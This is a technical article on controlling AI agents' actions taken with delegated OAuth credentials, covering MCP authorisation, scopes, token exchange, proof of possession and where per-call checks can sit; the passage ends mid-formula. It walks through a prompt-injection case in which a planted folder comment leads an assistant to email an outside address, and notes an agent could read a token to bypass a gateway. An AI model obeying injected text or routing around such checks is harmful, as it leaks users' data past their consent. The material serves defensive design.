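# Runtime enforcement of AI agent actions performed through delegated credentials

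## OAuth delegation and the path of an agent's call

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out requests by taking actions such as searching files, changing records, sending messages or making payments. The agent usually accesses the services it needs with a delegated credential, a token or key that carries authority lent by a user or an organisation. Runtime enforcement covers the controls that operate while the agent is working, when a call is about to use that credential. Training a model to behave well and vetting an agent before installation both happen earlier.

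Many delegated credentials come from OAuth, a family of internet standards for giving an application limited access to someone's account. OAuth is older than language-model agents, and its designers had simpler applications in mind.

### The four parties to an OAuth grant

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data typically asked for the user's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed the consequences. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. In Hardt's example of access with OAuth, a printing service needs photos from a photo-sharing site. The user logs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service its own token.

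OAuth defines four roles. The user, whom the standard calls the resource owner, can grant access to a resource. The client is the application that requests this access to act on the user's behalf. The authorisation server records the user's consent and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data or performs the action. One company may run both servers.

In the most common arrangement for applications that act for a person, the client sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, where she logs in and sees what access the client is requesting. If she agrees, the browser returns to the client with a short code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client never receives her password. It sends the token with each request, and the resource server validates it before serving the request.

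Scopes, which are named permissions such as permission to send mail, limit what the client can do with the user's consent. Access tokens expire, but the client may also hold a longer-lived refresh token, which it sends only to the authorisation server to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. A user who clicked "allow" once may therefore still be delegating her authority months later.

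Most access tokens are bearer tokens. The companion standard on their use, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Anyone who steals such a token can use it until it expires or the authorisation server revokes it. Even if it has not been stolen, a valid token shows the resource server only that somebody granted a permission earlier, not why the present request is being made.

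### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector links an agent to an outside service and presents that service's operations as tools, which are functions the model can request by name. Developers can write a connector for a single product or follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agent applications discover and call tools. The announcement of the protocol's current version on 28 July 2026 reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), although downloads are a poor guide to how many agents are in use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions.

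The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user talks to, such as a desktop assistant. It manages the exchange with the model, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each server. The server is the connector that exposes the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet. It receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a connector about to send an email does not have the conversation in which the user asked for it.

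Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client is an OAuth client and the MCP server is a resource server, following the draft of OAuth 2.1. An early version of that draft, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), combined OAuth 2.0 with later security guidance and dropped features that had proved insecure. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead. When an MCP server stands in front of another company's service, it is also a client of that service. It needs a separate token for the service because the specification forbids it to accept or pass on tokens meant for anyone else. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) explains that this rule exists because someone could replay tokens from a server that forwards them.

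### One call, from request to log entry

Suppose a user tells her assistant to send the approved summary to Alice. She linked her mail account to the assistant some months ago, authorising the mail connector through the mail provider's authorisation server to send messages for her. The connector has held a refresh token ever since. The summary is in a shared folder, and her manager approved its text yesterday.

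Her consent at the mail provider, her manager's approval and her request this morning are separate acts, and the token records only the consent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They use "grant" for the authority a user delegates for a task and "approval" for an explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation.

The assistant first searches the folder for the summary and looks Alice up in the company directory. Each of those steps is a tool call in its own right. It then has what it needs for the email, and the request that eventually reaches the mail connector looks roughly like this:

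```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_message",
            "arguments": {"to": "alice@example.com",
                          "attachment": "summary-final.pdf"}}}
```

The call takes the following path.

1. The model proposes the call by producing structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Nothing outside the host has changed yet.
2. The host parses the text, matches it to a tool that the mail connector offers, and hands it to the MCP client for that connector. It may show the call to the user first. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require this, and it leaves the form of the interaction to developers.
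3. The connector receives the request together with the host's access token for the connector, and checks that the token is valid and names the connector as its intended recipient.
4. The connector translates the request into the mail service's own format and attaches its access token for that service. If the token has expired, it uses the refresh token to get another.
5. The mail service validates the token. It rejects an expired or revoked one, and it also rejects a valid one that lacks permission to send.
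6. The mail service sends the message.
7. The host, the connector and the mail service write whatever log entries their operators have configured, and the result travels back to the model, which may propose a further call.

The model never holds either token. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) recommends this separation but acknowledges that many working systems lack it, because developers pass keys into tool wrappers or expose tokens through tool configuration. The separation prevents the model from leaking a token, but the model can still propose a harmful call, and the connector will attach a valid token to it as it would to any other call.

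### Before and after execution

The call executes when the mail service sends the message. Until then, any component on the path can prevent this by dropping the call, altering its arguments or refusing the token. Afterwards, the summary is in Alice's mailbox or someone else's. The user or her organisation can then find out what happened, revoke the token so that no more messages go out, and ask the recipient to delete the file. A pre-execution check finishes before the service carries out the call, and a post-execution control begins afterwards.

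The same software can prevent an action or only detect it, depending on whether its check finishes before the action happens. A program that inspects outgoing messages for confidential material prevents disclosure if the connector waits for the result before sending. If the connector sends the message while the inspection is still running, the program can only raise an alarm.

Each call executes separately, so by the time the assistant proposes the email, the folder search has already run and the summary's text has left the file service. If the model should never have read that document, blocking the email is too late. It can also be hard to tell whether a call has executed. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws the approval. They also describe a failed acknowledgement that leaves delivery uncertain. A host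 that receives no reply and retries may send the summary twice.

### Why agents strain the arrangement

A person who lets a printing service access her photos can predict fairly well what it will do with them, because developers fixed its behaviour in code. An agent's user normally states a goal, and the agent works out the operations as it goes. Zhou and Zhang observe that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates her authority, since the agent may discover a resource or change tools only after examining earlier results. But OAuth captures consent once, when the user grants access, and Dissanayaka writes that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined.

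The model selects which calls to make. MCP describes its tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on context and the user's prompts. According to Auth0, two runs of the same prompt on the same data can produce different sequences of calls, so a consent screen could not list them in advance. Auth0 sells authorisation software and has an interest in stressing this problem, but it grants that OAuth scopes and service accounts can work well for agents if developers scope them strictly and add enforcement at run time.

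The text an agent reads can also change what it does. Prompt injection is text that causes the agent to follow instructions from someone other than its user. For example, someone could add a comment to the shared folder stating that all approved summaries must also go to a certain outside address. If the model complies, it proposes an email with two recipients. The host receives a well-formed call, the connector attaches a genuine token, and the mail service confirms that the token permits sending. The email therefore passes every OAuth check and goes to both recipients.

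Preventing retrieved text from influencing the agent would not solve the problem, because the assistant also found Alice's address in retrieved text. Zhou and Zhang separate influence from authority. A trusted directory may supply evidence about who Alice is, but neither the directory nor a document in the folder has the authority to approve disclosure to somebody else. To apply that distinction, a system needs to know where each piece of information came from and what its source is entitled to decide, which an access token does not record.

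### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

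Hardy traced the problem to the licence the staff had added, since the code that wrote the output was correct when it was written. With the licence, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the licence itself and the permissions of whoever invoked it, and it could not specify which one a given write should use. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a reference the user had supplied, and its licence over the system directory would not apply to that write.

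Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Hardy's compiler received the file name as a distinct input, which a programmer could at least have marked as coming from the user. A model receives the user's request and the folder's contents as one body of text, so even someone examining the case afterwards may not be able to tell which part prompted a particular call. Connectors can also become confused deputies without any model being at fault. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers can exploit servers that act as intermediaries to other companies' services, for instance with stolen authorisation codes.

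### Least privilege, complete mediation and the two policy points

Two principles for limiting such damage go back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege requires that a program hold only the authority its job needs. A mail connector that only sends should have no permission to read or delete. The authority an agent needs depends partly on the plan the model picks. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the assistant can process records locally or through a hosted service, and using the service requires permission to disclose the records to another party. Least privilege is also limited by how fine-grained the available permissions are. The narrowest permission available for sending mail may still allow sending to any address.

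Complete mediation requires a check on every access to a protected resource, even by a program that passed an earlier check. Surapani and colleagues apply this to agents by deciding whether to allow each tool call, rather than relying on a broad credential granted at the start of a session. They include reads as well as writes, since an agent can combine what it reads in one place with what it sends from another. Checking only the call may still miss some effects, because one call can trigger others in downstream services.

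Applying these principles involves two functions that engineers usually separate. An enforcement point is a component the call must pass through, which can let the call run, change it or stop it. A decision point applies the policy and determines which of these the enforcement point does. In the example, the connector could hold the email while a policy service compares the recipient with a list of permitted addresses. The mail service is also an enforcement point, but with a plain OAuth check it verifies only that the token is valid and covers sending.

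The quality of the decision depends on what information reaches the decision point. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by the chain of parties behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of the request's origin. For the message to Alice, the mail service has the operation, the recipient and the scope. The host has the user's actual words, and the record of her manager's approval may be in neither system.

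## What a token permits and whom it names

The access token sets the first limit on the assistant's email to Alice. If the request falls outside the token's permissions, the mail service refuses it, even if the host and the connector have already allowed it. When a token permits more than the task needs, another check has to impose any tighter restriction.

Authorisation servers often issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a list of named values, called claims, that the server has signed. A token for the mail connector might contain the claims below. The notes after the slashes are not part of the token.

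```
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",     // authorisation server that issued it
  "sub": "user@example.com",      // user who gave consent
  "client_id": "mail-connector",  // application that requested it
  "aud": "mail.example.com",      // service that should accept it
  "scope": "mail.send",           // what it permits
  "exp": 1791367200               // expires 10:00 UTC, 7 October 2026
}
```

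The signature lets the mail service detect any alteration, so the connector cannot widen its permissions by editing the claims. Some authorisation servers issue random strings instead of signed claims. The resource server then has to query the authorisation server to find out what a string stands for, a step called introspection in OAuth.

### Scopes

The scope claim holds a list of permission names separated by spaces. Each provider chooses its own names and decides what they cover. If the connector's token contains only `mail.send`, the mail service will refuse to delete the user's inbox, whatever led the agent to propose the deletion, such as a mistake or prompt injection.

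A token with the `mail.send` scope lets an agent send any number of messages, with any attachments, to any recipient until the token expires. The scope therefore does not stop the agent from emailing an outside address when a comment in a shared folder prompts it to.

A provider could offer narrower scopes, such as one that covers only addresses inside the company, but it could hardly define one in advance for each recipient and each document. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) describes scopes as adequate for coarse requests, such as reading a user's profile, but inadequate for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

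### Rich Authorization Requests

Their specification lets a client describe the permission it wants as structured data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises OAuth, published it as RFC 9396. A request to send the approved summary to Alice could look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "mail_message",               // which set of rules applies
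    "locations": ["mail.example.com"],    // where the client may use it
    "actions": ["send"],                  // what it may do there
    "recipients": ["alice@example.com"],  // specific to this provider
    "attachment_hash": "9f2c...e1"        // specific to this provider
  }
]
```

Only `type` is required. The standard also defines reusable fields, including `locations`, `actions` and others for kinds of data, particular resources and levels of privilege. The last two fields in the example are made up, and a mail provider would have to define them itself. The hash is computed from the approved file's contents, so a different file with the same name would not match it.

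The client sends this object when it asks for authorisation, and the authorisation server uses it to ask for the user's consent. If she agrees, the server associates the details with the token and makes them available to the mail service, inside the token or through introspection. The mail service then has to compare them with each request. The authorisation server must reject any type or field it does not recognise, so that it cannot silently ignore a restriction the client has added.

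A mail service that enforced these details would reject the email with the extra recipient, or one with a substituted attachment. The user can also supply some of the details herself. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, a client asks for access to account information without saying which accounts, and the user picks them during authorisation. A mail provider could let her choose the recipient in the same way, so that text in the shared folder could not influence the address.

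The example does not limit how often the assistant may send the summary. It also requires the user to approve each message separately. Separate approval may be reasonable for a bank transfer, the standard's main example, but the user would probably tire of it if her assistant sent twenty emails a day. A provider could define a broader type that covered, say, a whole project team for a week, but it would permit more than any single task needs.

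The fields in an object combine, so a client that lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as kinds of data, requests all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

Comparing two sets of details is harder still. An authorisation server often needs to do this to tell whether a client is asking for more or less than the user has already approved. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that no standard method exists, because each provider decides what its fields mean. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. To confirm that an agent had passed on less authority than it received, software would need separate rules for each type.

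Clients must also know how to fill in the fields. An authorisation server can publish the names of the types it supports, but RFC 9396 defines no metadata to describe them, so developers have to agree on the contents privately (Zehavi, 2026). *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi's June 2026 draft, proposes a way for clients to discover the descriptions and a standard error for requests with insufficient detail. Both would help agents, which may encounter services for which no developer has prepared a request.

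### Audience and expiry

A scope usually describes what access a client wants but not where the client will use it. A scope called `read` could apply to a mail service or a file store. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020; RFC 8707) adds a `resource` parameter with which the client names the service it intends to call. The authorisation server can then restrict the token to that service through the `aud` (audience) claim.

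Audience restriction stops a service from using a token it has received at another service. Without it, a dishonest file service could present the assistant's token to the mail service, which might accept it. With the restriction, the mail service rejects a token whose audience is the file service.

The protection weakens if a token has several audiences, because each service can use the token at all the others. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one service per token. Even then, the refresh token may cover more services. In their example, a user grants access to her calendar and her contacts. The client requests an access token for the calendar alone, but its refresh token still covers both.

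RFC 8707 recommends that authorisation servers restrict a token's audience but does not require them to. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports that audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. Audience restriction also does not prevent a harmful request to the right service. The email with two recipients goes to the mail service, which is the audience the token names.

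Expiry limits how long a token works. Campbell and colleagues' sample tokens last an hour, after which a thief would need to steal another. An agent could still send a great many messages in that hour. If the connector holds a refresh token, the agent's authority also continues after the access token expires, until someone revokes the grant.

### Proof of possession

Fett and colleagues' own remedy for token theft, RFC 9449, requires the client to prove that it holds a secret key. The client generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests an access token, the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token:

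```
"cnf": {
  "jkt": "0ZcO...uA4I"    // fingerprint of the client's public key
}
```

With every later request, the client sends a new proof signed with the private key. The proof covers the HTTP method (such as POST), the address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. The mail service checks that the proof was signed with the key tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key.

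The proof does not cover the body of the request. If the mail service accepts all outgoing messages at one URL, the proofs for an email to Alice and an email to Bob contain the same method and URL, and neither includes the recipient. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it in transit.

They also warn that someone who controls the client can sign proofs with future dates and use them later from another machine. Their example is a bank employee who copies such proofs from a bank computer to get around the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied.

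Proof of possession protects against theft of the token but does little to prevent misuse by an agent that has legitimate access to it. Hardware may prevent hostile code inside the client from copying the private key, but the code can still have the client sign new proofs for as long as the client is online. Prompt injection leads to a similar result without hostile code, because the connector signs a proof for the email with two recipients as it would for any other email.

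### Impersonation and delegation

A service that receives a token may need to call another service to finish the job. If it cannot forward the token, it can ask the authorisation server for a different one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published as RFC 8693, defines how to do this. In its first example, a service exchanges the token it received for one that works only at a back-end service and expires after a minute.

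The new token can represent the user in two ways. With impersonation, it identifies only her:

```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "aud": "mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send"
}
```

To the mail service, the user appears to be sending the email herself. Jones and colleagues write that the impersonator is indistinguishable from the person it impersonates within the rights the token covers. The authorisation server can still limit those rights, make the token short-lived or allow only one use.

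With delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, which appears in an `act` claim, short for actor:

```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",          // on whose behalf
  "aud": "mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant.example.com"    // who is acting
  }
}
```

The mail service can now apply different rules to the user and her assistant. For example, it might let the user write to anyone but restrict the assistant to addresses inside the company. The service can't apply such a rule with an impersonation token, because the token doesn't distinguish the assistant from the user, and its log will show only the user's name. One practical advantage of impersonation is that the service can apply the user's existing permissions without being modified to interpret a new claim.

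Adding the `act` claim does not reduce what the token permits. Both tokens above allow the same emails unless the mail service has a rule about assistants. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of both kinds of token to reduce abuse.

To obtain a new token, the client sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user. It may add an actor token, which represents the party that will act for the user. Without an actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the client sends one, the server decides whether the new token names the actor. The subject token can contain a `may_act` claim that identifies who is allowed to act for the user, and the server can check this claim before issuing the new token. The server should also authenticate the client, because otherwise anyone who holds a stolen token can exchange it for others.

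### Chains of agents

Suppose the assistant passes the job of sending the summary to a separate mail agent, which obtains its own token through an exchange. The new token can record both agents by placing one `act` claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "aud": "mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent.example.com",     // acting now
    "act": {
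      "sub": "assistant.example.com"     // passed the task on
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only".

This rule means services don't have to interpret long histories, but it works poorly for agents. The assistant may have read the malicious comment and then written the instructions that the mail agent is following. Even if the company no longer trusts the assistant, a mail service that follows the standard cannot refuse the token on the grounds that the assistant appears in the chain. The authorisation server is better placed to act on that information, since it can refuse the exchange before the mail agent has a token.

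Nesting also records only a single line of delegation, but delegation among agents can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out. If two research agents had both asked the mail agent to send the summary, the nested claims would have no obvious place for the second. They sort the parties to a call into five layers: the user, the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool endpoint. The token above names the user, both agents and the mail service. It has no claim for the operator, although the operator may prohibit something the user has requested.

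After the exchange, the two tokens are largely independent. Renewing the original does not extend the new one, and revoking the original does not necessarily cancel the new one unless the authorisation server can pass the revocation on.

### Published standards and agent drafts

RFCs 8693 and 8707 date from early 2020, and RFCs 9396 and 9449 from 2023. All four are Proposed Standards, meaning the IETF has reviewed and approved them. None provides a common way to mark an actor as an AI agent rather than a person or an ordinary program.

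Several proposals address agents more directly, but they are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which are not standards. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications leave companies to represent delegated actors through their own incompatible conventions. The draft was published on 30 April 2026 and is set to expire on 1 November.

The working copy of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* distinguishes three identifiers. The `client_id` identifies the application's registration with the authorisation server, `sub` identifies the party that authorised the action, and the `sub` inside `act` identifies the party carrying it out. The separation matters for agents because one registered application may run many of them, and the `client_id` alone would not tell them apart. The draft also adds a field that classifies each party, so a service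 could recognise an agent automatically.

McGuinness wants the same structure to work in transaction tokens, which members of the IETF have been designing to carry the user's identity and the context of a request between services within a trusted domain. The draft cites the other token formats it covers by RFC number but refers to transaction tokens only by name, which suggests that they were not yet a published standard in April 2026. Another proposal, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, concerns the authentication and authorisation of AI agents. Its name indicates that it is an individual submission, since drafts that an IETF working group has adopted normally have "ietf" after "draft".

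### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes some of the optional protections above, including audience checks, compulsory for connectors that use its authorisation scheme. When the host's MCP client requests a token, it must use the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707 to name the connector it intends to call, even if the authorisation server does not support the parameter. The connector must verify that the token was meant for it and reject any other. If an authorisation server ignores the parameter and issues tokens with no audience, a compliant connector should therefore reject them.

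The connector may not pass on the tokens it receives, so it needs a separate token for the mail service. Any information about the user or the agent in the host's token therefore reaches the mail service only if the connector deliberately carries it over into the new token. The client, in turn, may send the connector only tokens issued by the connector's own authorisation server.

Issuer validation protects the earlier step in which the user consents. An agent application may use many authorisation servers, one or more for each connector, and a malicious server could try to trick the client into sending it a code that a legitimate server issued. The client must record the chosen server's identity before opening the browser. When the browser returns with a code, the client must compare that identity with the `iss` value in the response before sending the code anywhere.

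If the authorisation server has advertised that it includes this value but the response lacks it, the client must reject the response. If the server has never advertised it and the value is missing, the client proceeds, so the check does not yet protect users of those servers. According to the specification, a future revision is expected to require every authorisation server to send the value.

Step-up authorisation deals with a token that turns out to permit too little. Suppose the host's token lets the connector read mail but not send it. When the assistant proposes the email to Alice, the connector should refuse the call and name the missing scope:

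```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="mail.send"
```

A client that acts for a user should then request a new token, which may involve asking her for consent again. In an organisation with enterprise-managed authorisation, central policy may replace her consent. This lets an agent start with few permissions and get more only when a task requires them, and it gives someone a chance to stop the call before it takes effect.

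The new request should combine the scopes the client has asked for before with those the connector has just named. Otherwise the agent could gain permission to send mail but lose permission to read it. But the client's requests then grow with each new kind of operation, and an assistant that has worked for months may hold every permission it has ever needed. A host that wants to keep permissions narrow has to give up old ones on its own initiative.

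Prompt injection can also trigger a step-up request. If the comment in the shared folder causes the assistant to propose its first email, the connector will request `mail.send` as usual. The user may then see a request for permission to send mail, with no mention of the outside address or the comment that prompted it. She could easily approve it, since she did ask for an email.

These rules all govern the connection between the MCP client and the MCP server, here the host and the mail connector. They do not determine the scope, lifetime or claims of the token that the connector uses at the mail service. MCP authorisation builds on RFC 8707, but not on RFCs 8693, 9396 or 9449. A connector can follow the protocol exactly and still send the email with a broad bearer token that does not indicate to the mail service that an agent is involved.

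### How a policy loses its conditions

Zhou and Zhang use a case much like the email to Alice to show how a system can lose part of a user's authorisation even when every component works as designed. The user permits the assistant to send summary S to Alice, and the system correctly records the operation, document and recipient in a policy. But when the system obtains a credential, the closest available permission is a general one to send mail. The mail service correctly validates that credential and accepts a message to Bob, because it never received the restriction to Alice.

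They state what an implementation must satisfy to preserve the policy:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the policy that the user or her organisation has approved, here "send summary S to Alice".
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy. In this case it is a token with the scope `mail.send` and the mail service's check of that token.
- ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls would allow to happen. Here it includes any message to any address.
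- α is a mapping that translates those concrete effects into the policy's own terms. It might turn a request with an email address and a file into "send document S to Alice".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. In this case it contains only the delivery of S to Alice.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

Every effect that the controls allow must lie within the approved policy. The token in the example fails this condition because it allows a message to Bob, which is outside the policy. It fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob, because the condition applies to everything the controls would allow. A week without incidents would therefore not show that the system had preserved the policy.

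A system that blocked all email would satisfy the condition but be useless, so developers also have to check that permitted work can go ahead. The condition also doesn't establish that the policy was right. If the system had misunderstood the user and recorded Bob as the recipient, perfect enforcement would deliver the summary to the wrong person. Zhou and Zhang treat getting the policy right as a separate obligation. They recommend showing the user the limits when she approves the policy, then recording the version she approved.

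Much depends on the mapping α. The Rich Authorization Request shown earlier comes much closer to satisfying the condition because it specifies the recipient and the file. But if alice@example.com were a mailing list, a message to that address would reach people the policy does not mention. Whoever writes the mapping must know how the mail service resolves addresses, which the token does not specify.

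Zhou and Zhang explain when software can check the condition automatically. Developers must express the policy and the tool's effects in a formal language simple enough for a program to decide every comparison. The mapping from a call to its effects must include every resource the call might affect, even if it sometimes includes too many. The system must also prevent the tool from acting through routes that the controls do not cover. A mail connector with a few well-defined operations might meet these requirements, but they would be much harder to meet for a tool that runs arbitrary code.

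A check on individual operations cannot enforce a policy that limits what happens over several calls. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and her agent delegates the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Enforcing such a policy requires checking the whole history of calls, which in this case means keeping a shared record of what the agents have already bought or reserved.

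Researchers have tried to put more of the policy into the credential itself. Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, which uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific invocations, and CAPMAS, in which an agent can narrow a token's permissions but not widen them when passing it on. This keeps a second agent from gaining more authority than the first, but it does not help if the first token was already too broad. CAPMAS relies on matching the task's meaning to the available permissions to choose that initial scope.

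Zhou and Zhang also suggest that each tool should come with an "effect contract" describing what data the tool may send, who may receive that data and what the tool may change. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the approved policy before letting the tool run. It would let unauthorised actions through if the contract omitted an effect, and block legitimate work if the contract listed effects the tool cannot produce. Developers would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed, because a tool could start forwarding data to another company while keeping the same name and arguments.

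For the email to Alice, the mail service can enforce the restriction on the recipient if it supports sufficiently detailed permissions. If it offers only `mail.send`, another component has to check the recipient against the policy before the request reaches the mail service.

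## Where a call can be checked before it runs

A check on the email's recipient could run at several points between the model and the mail service. Surapani and colleagues compare six, including the orchestrator, tool adapter, gateway and sandbox. The orchestrator is the software that runs the agent, passes the model's proposals to tools and starts any sub-agents. In the email example, it is part of the host. A tool adapter is the code that wraps a single tool. A gateway is a server that relays calls to one or more services, and a sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach.

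| Placement | Information available | What it can block | How a harmful call can get past | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name, schema and proposed arguments | Tools and arguments the task does not need | A sub-agent calls the tool by another route | Low |
| In the orchestrator | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Calls that are unsafe because of what came before | Software outside that framework makes the call | Low to moderate |
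| In the tool adapter | The tool and its exact arguments | A forbidden recipient or amount | The tool has side effects its arguments do not reveal | Low |
| At a gateway or tool server | Endpoint, object, method and token claims | Operations and resources outside the policy | A program with a usable token contacts the service directly | Moderate |
| At the sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Access to other files, programs or hosts | The call uses a connection the sandbox permits | Moderate |
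| At the resource server | The operation, the resource and the token | Anything the token does not permit | The call falls within the token's permissions | Low to moderate |

The delays are general ratings by Surapani and colleagues, who did not measure them.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that checks tool calls in the orchestrator. It runs on Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi raises an event before it dispatches each tool call, and CapScope can then abort the call and send the model a reason. The host sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output, so text in those files cannot influence it. Sub-agents receive their authority within that ceiling. A developer who wants the same protection in another framework has to confirm that it offers a suitable event.

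*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common framework defaults treat making a tool available as authorising its use. Removing the mail tool from the model's list prevents the assistant from calling it, but if the tool stays on the list, something else has to check on each call whether the recipient may receive the summary.

An adapter can also change a call instead of blocking it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that rewrites arguments to remove private data a tool does not need. The same core wraps tool functions in the AutoGen framework, places a proxy in front of tools in LangChain, and intercepts `tools/call` requests in MCP. Privacy results were identical in all three, but the evaluation used scripted calls with preset variations rather than live models.

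### Task context and control over the resource

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check closer to the resource is harder to avoid and has more power to enforce its decision, but it has less information about the task than a check closer to the model.

The orchestrator has the user's request to send the approved summary to Alice. It may also have a record that the second address came from a comment in the shared folder, but it controls only the calls that pass through it. The mail service handles every message the agent sends, including any that bypass the orchestrator. However, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that the service cannot distinguish one action from any other that the token's scope permits. A token that named the assistant or the recipient would help only if every component on the path preserved that information.

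A check that has every argument may still miss a data leak. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested per-call authorisation with live models and unmodified third-party MCP servers, and reports that such checks cannot inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. If the assistant pasted salary figures into the email to Alice, the check could allow it because the tool and the recipient would both be correct.

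Surapani and colleagues recommend checking a call at several points along its path. The orchestrator would remove irrelevant tools, the adapter would validate arguments, and the gateway would apply resource policies. A sandbox would limit effects on the host machine, and the resource server would confirm the final operation. Each check adds some delay, and the organisation has to keep the policies consistent.

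### Why possession of the token matters

Suppose the company sends all mail calls through a gateway that allows only internal recipients. If the assistant can run code and read the mail token from an environment variable, it can send a request straight to the mail service. The mail service accepts the request because the token is genuine. The gateway never receives the request, so it cannot block or log it.

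The company could close this route by having the mail service accept requests only from the gateway, or by blocking the assistant's other network connections. It could also keep the token from the assistant by using a credential broker, which holds the token and attaches it only to calls that pass a check.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system of this kind that treats both the model and the responses from connected services as untrusted. MiniScope would handle the request to send the summary as follows.

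1. The user asks the assistant to send the approved summary to Alice.
2. The assistant submits a plan to MiniScope that lists the tool calls it expects to make and how data will pass between them.
3. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. It asks the user to approve any scope she has not already granted.
4. MiniScope gives the assistant a session token, which works only with MiniScope.
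5. The assistant proposes the email and attaches the session token.
6. MiniScope intercepts the call and checks it against the permissions for that session. If the check succeeds, MiniScope replaces the session token with the user's real credential and forwards the call.
7. The mail service sends the message and returns a result.
8. The assistant reports back to the user.

At step 4, MiniScope gives the agent a session token instead of the real credential, so the agent has to go through MiniScope for every call. With the real credential, a malicious agent could submit a harmless plan and then use the credential for something else.

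To choose the scopes at step 3, MiniScope first works out which API methods each scope authorises. If one scope authorises every method that another does, MiniScope treats the first as broader. Scope names can be misleading about breadth. In Google Calendar, a scope whose name suggests it covers only public events authorises more methods than the general scope for reading events.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor result, because several scopes may authorise the same method. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Zhu and colleagues instead solve an optimisation problem:

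minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), over all scopes v

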